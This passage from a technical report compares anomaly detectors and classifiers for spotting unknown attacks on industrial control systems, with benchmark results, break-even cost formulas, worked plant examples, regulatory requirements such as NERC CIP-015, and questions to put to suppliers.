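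The researchers used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 with about 1.8 million flows. They withheld two attacks from training: Heartbleed, which reads a server's memory through a flaw in encryption software, and SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web request. They trained every detector 20 times and averaged the results. The last two columns give the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the attack's flows.

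| Detector | AUROC, Heartbleed | AUROC, SQL injection | False positives, Heartbleed | False positives, SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Plain neural classifier | 0.07 | 0.996 | 99% | 0.6% |
| Siamese network, trained on pairs of labelled flows | 0.69 | 0.997 | 33% | 0.7% |
| Autoencoder, normal-only | 0.995 | 0.69 | 2.3% | 35% |
| Deep SVDD, normal-only | 0.986 | 0.72 | 9.5% | 60% |
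| DUAD, an autoencoder that removes outliers from its training data | 0.987 | 0.88 | 1.9% | 22% |

With an AUROC of 0.07, the plain classifier typically rated a Heartbleed flow as more normal than 93% of normal flows. Wilkie and colleagues do not explain the results attack by attack, but the difference in training may explain them. Heartbleed is probably unusual in ways that the known attacks are not, so the autoencoder reconstructs it badly while the classifier rates it as clearly normal, like the false pressure reading of 0 bar. SQL injection probably looks much like ordinary web traffic, which the autoencoder reconstructs well. The classifier's training data included two other web attacks, so it had learned how such requests differ from normal ones.

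CLAD did well on both, which suggests that varied attack labels need not cause the bias that Ye and colleagues found. However, two attacks are a very small sample. Heartbleed is almost certainly the smallest attack class in the dataset, with only 11 flows. If the detector scored just one of those 11 flows below every normal flow, the AUROC would fall by about 0.09. The 20 repetitions measure how much results vary between training runs, but not between attacks. Withholding each of the other 11 attack types in turn would have been a much stronger test.

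The false positive rates are also high for an operator. The dataset contains more than a million normal flows from five days, so a rate of 0.7% means over 1,400 false alarms a day.

In a separate experiment, the researchers withheld two other attack types and measured each flow's distance from the average normal direction, on a scale where opposite directions are 2 apart. Normal flows averaged 0.004, known attacks 1.92 and withheld attacks 0.043. The withheld attacks were far closer to normal traffic than to known attacks, although the paper describes them as at right angles to normal traffic. A threshold halfway between normal traffic and known attacks would have missed nearly all of them, so an engineer using CLAD should set the threshold using only normal data.

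### Open-set recognition

Operators usually want a detector to identify the attack as well as raise an alarm. Open-set recognition identifies known attacks and labels anything that fits none of the known classes as unknown. The simplest version, which Zaro tried, labels an input as unknown when the classifier's confidence is low.

Wilkie and colleagues describe several alternatives:

- **A two-stage detector** combines an anomaly detector with a classifier. It labels a sample unknown if the anomaly score is too high and otherwise reports the classifier's answer.
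- **DOC** gives each known class its own yes-or-no output. It then fits a bell curve to each output's values in training and rejects samples that are unlikely under these curves.
- **OpenMax** takes the values in a trained classifier's second-to-last layer, measures how far each sample lies from its class average, and fits a distribution to those distances. It rejects samples that are too far away.
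- **CLOSR**, their own method, applies the CLAD loss to each class separately, including normal traffic, so every class gets its own central direction. A sample at roughly right angles to all of these directions is unknown.

CLOSR squares the cosine of the angle between a flow and each class's central direction, then averages the squares, giving more weight to more likely classes. A flow that closely matches normal traffic might have a cosine of 0.95 for that class, which squares to about 0.9. A flow with a cosine of 0.1 for every class averages 0.01, so CLOSR reports it as unknown.

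| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, unknown against known |
|---|---|---|
| CLOSR | 99.5% | 0.974 |
| Two-stage detector | 99.7% | 0.801 |
| OpenMax | 99.6% | 0.720 |
| DOC | 99.6% | 0.570 |

All four methods classify the known classes almost equally well, so accuracy on known classes does not show how well a method handles unknown ones. The only unknown attacks were again Heartbleed and SQL injection. The AUROC also counts mistaking a new attack for a known one as an error. That mistake would send the operator looking for the wrong cause, but it would still raise an alarm. Mistaking a new attack for normal traffic is worse because it raises no alarm, so a test report should count the two errors separately.

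CLOSR can also run beside a more accurate classifier, which identifies the attack whenever CLOSR labels the sample as familiar. A plant that already has a good classifier can therefore keep it.

### Training a classifier on a detector's own labels

A plant with no attack labels could try to make its own. A normal-only detector labels unsorted data, and a classifier then trains on those labels. Alzubi and Stahl (2026), in *UNAD+*, propose a detector of this kind for network traffic:

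1. Train 50 LOF detectors and 50 isolation forests, each on a random sample of normal traffic.
2. Let the 100 detectors vote on new traffic, weighting each vote by that detector's F1 on validation data.
3. Ask an expert to check some of the resulting labels.
4. Train a random forest on the labelled traffic and the original normal data, adding artificial samples until both classes are the same size.
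5. Use the random forest to correct the first stage's verdicts.

According to Alzubi and Stahl, the random forest reduced the false positive rate from 11.3% to 0.18% on CIC-IDS2017 and from 6.4% to 2.8% on NSL-KDD. F1 rose to about 98% on both datasets.

These figures appear to depend on true labels that a plant would not have. The researchers trained the random forest only on samples the first stage had classified correctly, and tested it only on samples the first stage had got wrong. On NSL-KDD, the first stage made 2,383 errors in 35,140 samples, and the random forest corrected 74% of them, leaving about 619. If the other verdicts stayed the same, the accuracy would be 1 − 619/35,140, or 98.24%, which is the figure reported for the whole system. The same calculation gives the reported 99.19% on CIC-IDS2017. In real use, nobody knows which verdicts are wrong, so the random forest would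 have to judge all the traffic and would also change some correct verdicts to wrong ones. The vote weights, which are based on F1, need labelled attacks too.

Even with correct labels, a classifier trained this way learns little about attacks that the first stage rarely catches. On CIC-IDS2017, the random forest had eight examples of one attack type and one example of SQL injection, and it did not improve detection of either. The problem is worse when the labels come directly from the detector. If a range check labelled the example tank's data, it would mark attack A as an attack and attacks B and C as normal, so a classifier trained on those labels would learn to treat a frozen reading of 60 cm as normal.

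*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), which looks for anomalies in networks of linked records, limits the opposite error, labelling normal samples as attacks. It sorts the scores of n held-back normal samples from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 999 samples and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. If normal operation has not changed, a new normal sample has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it.

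Labelling even 1% of a plant's recording as attacks may be too much. A recording with a million normal seconds and one ten-minute attack could yield up to 10,000 false attack labels and at most 600 correct ones. Most of the classifier's attack examples would then be unusual but harmless behaviour, unless someone who knows the plant checked the labels first.

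## Choosing a detector for a particular plant

A detector's test results at one plant don't reliably predict how well it will work at another. Wolsing notes that two industrial control systems are rarely identical, and lists too little attention to selecting and deploying detectors as one of the field's main problems. An engineer therefore has to start with the plant's own records and staff.

### Five questions about the plant

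| Question | How to answer it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Do labelled attacks from this plant exist? | Count distinct attacks, not samples | With none, there is nothing reliable to train a classifier on. A handful may be worth more for testing than for training. |
| How many alarms can staff examine? | Time a few investigations of unexplained deviations | This sets the false positive rate at which to compare all candidates. |
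| How regular is normal operation? | Train on part of a normal recording and count false alarms on the rest | If there are too many, a normal-only detector suits only the most regular data, such as message types. |
| How often does normal operation change? | Count the new settings, repairs and seasonal shifts in a year | Each change may require new normal data, and a classifier may need new attack labels too. |
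| What would a missed attack and a needless shutdown cost? | Ask the plant's safety and production staff for a range | This determines how many extra false alarms a gain in recall is worth. |

The first question is whether the plant has labelled attacks, because the answer can settle the choice of detector. Most plants have no recorded attacks, and classifiers trained on another plant's attacks did badly when Wang moved them between a gas pipeline and a water tank.

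The answers also limit one another. For example, if a plant changes its settings every month, its engineers can never complete the three-month check that the detector raises fewer than one false alarm a month. They have to either accept a weaker guarantee or give the detector the settings as inputs.

### The break-even share of unknown attacks

If a plant does have labelled attacks, the choice depends on how many future attacks will be of unknown types. Let u be that share. Suppose both detectors have the same false positive rate, the classifier's recall on known attacks is higher by a, and the normal-only detector's recall on unknown attacks is higher by b. The two have equal overall recall when the classifier's gain on known attacks matches its loss on unknown ones:

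(1 − u) × a = u × b

u = a / (a + b)

For example, suppose the classifier catches 95% of known attacks and 38% of unknown ones, while the normal-only detector catches 75% and 65%. Then a is 0.20, b is 0.27, and the break-even share is 0.20/0.47, or about 43%. At that share, each detector catches 71% of all attacks. If more than 43% of attacks are unknown, the normal-only detector catches more.

| Change to the example | a | b | Break-even share |
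|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.27 | 43% |
| Normal-only detector catches 90% of known attacks | 0.05 | 0.27 | 16% |
| Normal-only detector catches 55% of known attacks | 0.40 | 0.27 | 60% |
| Classifier catches 10% of unknown attacks | 0.20 | 0.55 | 27% |
| Classifier catches 60% of unknown attacks | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Classifier catches 76% of unknown attacks | 0.20 | −0.11 | None; the classifier is always better |

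The last row is a realistic possibility because it uses the average recall of Zaro's random forest on withheld attack families. The formula applies only when each detector outperforms the other on one kind of attack.

The normal-only detector trains on no attacks, so it may catch the same share r of known and new ones. If it does, the break-even share of new attacks is the classifier's recall on known attacks minus r, divided by its recall on known attacks minus its recall on new ones. With r at 70% and classifier recalls of 95% and 38%, that is 0.25/0.57, or 44%.

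These percentages are shares of attacks, so they are not comparable with Zoppi and colleagues' 10% crossover, which is a share of all samples.

The share of unknown attacks, u, is the hardest number to obtain because nobody can count attacks that have yet to be invented. Past incidents probably give too low an estimate. An intruder who learns which attacks a classifier was trained on can choose another, so installing the classifier may itself raise u. A range is therefore more honest than a single figure. If an engineer thinks u is between 50% and 90%, the normal-only detector is the better choice throughout that range in the original example. If the range is 20% to 60%, the better choice depends on where u falls within it, and running both detectors within one false-alarm budget becomes more attractive.

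### Adding the costs

Equal recall does not mean equal losses if unknown attacks do more damage. Suppose a missed unknown attack costs m times as much as a missed known one. The break-even share becomes

u = a / (a + m × b)

With m at 3, it falls from 43% to 20%. A higher m is plausible where new attacks come from skilled intruders who have studied the plant, but m would be hard to measure.

The normal-only detector may also raise more false alarms. It is still worth choosing if

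attacks a year × cost of a miss × [u × b − (1 − u) × a] > extra false alarms a year × cost of each

The term in square brackets is its gain in overall recall. With the original recalls and u at 60%, the gain is 0.162 − 0.080, or 8.2 percentage points. If the plant expects one attack every five years and a miss costs $1 million, the gain is worth $16,400 a year. At $50 of staff time per false alarm, that justifies 328 extra false alarms a year, or slightly fewer than one a day. If every alarm triggered a shutdown costing $20,000, the gain would not justify even one extra false alarm a year.

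For a miss that costs $100 million, the same calculation would justify 90 extra false alarms a day. Staff would soon stop investigating them, so the recall assumed in the formula would overstate how many attacks the plant catches. It therefore makes sense to rule out detectors that raise more alarms than staff can examine before comparing costs.

### A steady water plant with no attack records

Suppose a town's waterworks repeats a similar cycle every day and has stored a year of readings that contain no known attacks. Its operators can investigate one unexplained alarm a day.

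The waterworks has no attacks to train a classifier on, so it needs a detector trained only on normal data. Range checks and learned physical equations are a sensible start, with a cumulative sum of signed errors to catch slow drifts. On SWaT, GeCo raised four false alarms in about four days, which would use up the operators' whole allowance. It may raise fewer at the waterworks, which has a year of data rather than SWaT's week, but the operators can only find out by counting false alarms on their own data.

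The engineer could hold back one week from each month, 84 days in all, and train on the rest, so that both parts cover every season. If the detector raises no false alarms in the held-back weeks, it probably raises fewer than one every 28 days on average. Because the detector has also trained on data from after each held-back week, the engineer should also test it on new readings before anyone relies on its alarms.

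Testing recall is harder. The engineer can alter a copy of the recording without endangering the water supply, but the copy won't show how the process would have reacted. For example, attack B on the example tank freezes the level reading at 60 cm. In the altered copy the pump still stops on time, because the true level reached 80 cm on the day of the recording, but in a real attack it would keep running. A detector could catch the altered copy because the pump stopped at a reading of 60 cm, which would never happen in the real attack. Even a simple simulation of the tank and its controller would be a better test.

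### A vehicle fleet with many labelled attacks

Suppose a company runs 2,000 delivery vans and has recorded 30 types of attack at a test track. The vans carry different loads over hills, motorways and city streets.

Fleet size makes false alarms the main constraint. If each van drives four hours a day and its detector makes one decision a second, the fleet makes 28.8 million decisions a day. If analysts can examine 100 alarms a day, the false positive rate can be at most about one in 288,000. With a threshold strict enough to meet that limit, a normal-only detector trained on the vans' movements would probably miss most attacks, because harmless but unusual driving would also score high.

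Suppose that at this rate the classifier catches 80% of known attacks and 20% of unknown ones, while the normal-only detector catches 25% of each. The two detectors would catch equally many attacks if 0.55/0.60, or 92%, of attacks were unknown. These recalls are invented, and published vehicle tests provide few real figures to replace them. The company could measure its own recalls with a leave-one-attack-out test that also holds back whole journeys and whole vans. Unless nearly all future attacks are new, a classifier is the better choice for the movement data. For messages between a van's computers, a list of permitted types could catch some unknown attacks with very few false alarms.

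A fleet also has an advantage over a single plant, because once analysts confirm a new attack on one van, they can label it and retrain the classifier for the other 1,999. This helps if an attacker works through the fleet slowly, but not if they strike every van at once.

A needless shutdown also has different consequences. Stopping a van on a motorway could kill someone, so the detector should be able to block remote commands that a moving van does not need, but not to apply the brakes.

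### What standards and regulators ask for

North America's electricity grid has the most specific rule. NERC, which sets the grid's reliability standards, requires operators of the more critical control systems to monitor their internal networks. Under *CIP-015-1*, they must collect network data, use at least one method to detect anomalous activity, and use at least one to evaluate what they detect. Operators can offer records of detected events, configuration settings or a documented baseline as evidence of compliance. The standard sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate, and it does not require operators to test detectors on attacks, known or unknown.

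It also leaves the type of detector open. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025), a non-binding explanatory document, defines "anomalous" traffic as unexpected, undesired, unusual or undetermined. It accepts both comparison with a learned baseline and signatures of known attacks. FERC, the US energy regulator, had originally asked for baselines of network traffic, but the drafting team's responses in NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024) treat a baseline as one way to comply. An operator could therefore meet the requirement with a detector that recognises only known attacks.

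The rule also does not cover everything a process monitor would need, because NERC does not require operators to collect data from serial connections or 4–20 mA circuits, the analogue wiring that carries many sensor readings. NERC also regards suppressing alerts during maintenance as a sign of a mature system, although an intruder who knows the maintenance schedule could exploit this.

The rule, CIP-015-1, becomes enforceable on 1 October 2028, and CIP-015-2 replaces it a year later, according to Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026). Dragos, which sells industrial monitoring tools, reports in *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) that FERC approved the new version on 10 August 2026 and that the last obligations start in October 2031. The new version adds systems that control electronic and physical access, but the December 2025 draft did not change the wording on detection.

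NIST's voluntary guidance covers detector setup in more detail. It recommends that operators base alarm thresholds on normal network traffic, human activity and process behaviour, and try sensors in a test environment before tuning them on real traffic. At remote sites, thresholds may need to allow for the time staff take to arrive. The guidance also recommends testing the detection process regularly, but its detection chapter does not call for tests on attack types absent from training. A revision may go further, since NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on behavioural anomaly detection and machine learning.

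NIST staff and colleagues also installed four commercial detectors of this kind, one at a time, on a robotic workstation and a simulated chemical plant, and detected 16 classes of anomalous event, including new devices, altered controller programs and abnormal process values (McCarthy, Powell and colleagues, 2020, *Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems*). This shows the products can work, but the scenarios differed between products, so the results cannot be used to rank them. The summary of findings also gives no false alarm rates, which a buyer would need.

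IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, is less specific. The Art of Service's *IEC 62443 62443-3-3-FR6-SR-6-2* paraphrases its monitoring requirement as being able to continuously monitor security-relevant events by means suited to control systems. That wording does not require testing on unknown attacks, and Dragos describes the series as technology neutral. ELOT's draft amendment, *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), modifies the clause on continuous monitoring, so the requirement for individual components may change.

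Compliance with these texts is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a new attack, and a buyer has to ask for better evidence separately.

### What to demand from a supplier

Help Net Security suggests asking which measure the supplier tuned the detector for, how it copes with harmless changes in packet timing, and what it does in a process state it has never encountered. The question about tuning matters because researchers at RWTH Aachen University compared ways of converting continuous sensor readings into categories and found that different methods did best on accuracy, on recall and on measures that include timing.

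A buyer should also ask for:

1. A list of all the data used to train and tune the detector, including any attack labels used to choose its threshold or settings, and an account of how someone checked the normal data for attacks.
2. Recall on each attack type, at a false positive rate fixed on normal data. If attack labels influenced the detector, this should include recall with that type withheld, for every random seed.
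3. The number of distinct attacks behind each figure. To support a claim of at least 90% recall with 95% confidence, a detector has to catch 29 out of 29.
4. The delay before each alarm, and a description of every attack the detector missed.
5. The number of false alarms per day at a plant that played no part in development, including periods of maintenance and restarts.
6. The same results for a simple range check on the same data.

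Comparing a detector with a range check helps buyers avoid choosing it just because its technology is impressive. The Aachen researchers also used SWaT to test a detector based on a large language model. Monitoring the whole plant required more than the computer's 96 GB of memory, and monitoring its parts separately produced almost constant alarms in nearly all of them. Newer models may do better, but the supplier should have to demonstrate that they do.

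Finally, the buyer should run a trial at the plant. The supplier connects the detector with read-only access, trains it and then fixes the threshold. If the plant can tolerate one false alarm a week, the trial needs about 21 days without one. To measure recall, the buyer should choose the test attacks, keep them secret until the threshold is fixed, and run them on a test rig or simulator. If the supplier adjusts the detector after seeing the results, the buyer needs new attacks and another 21 days.
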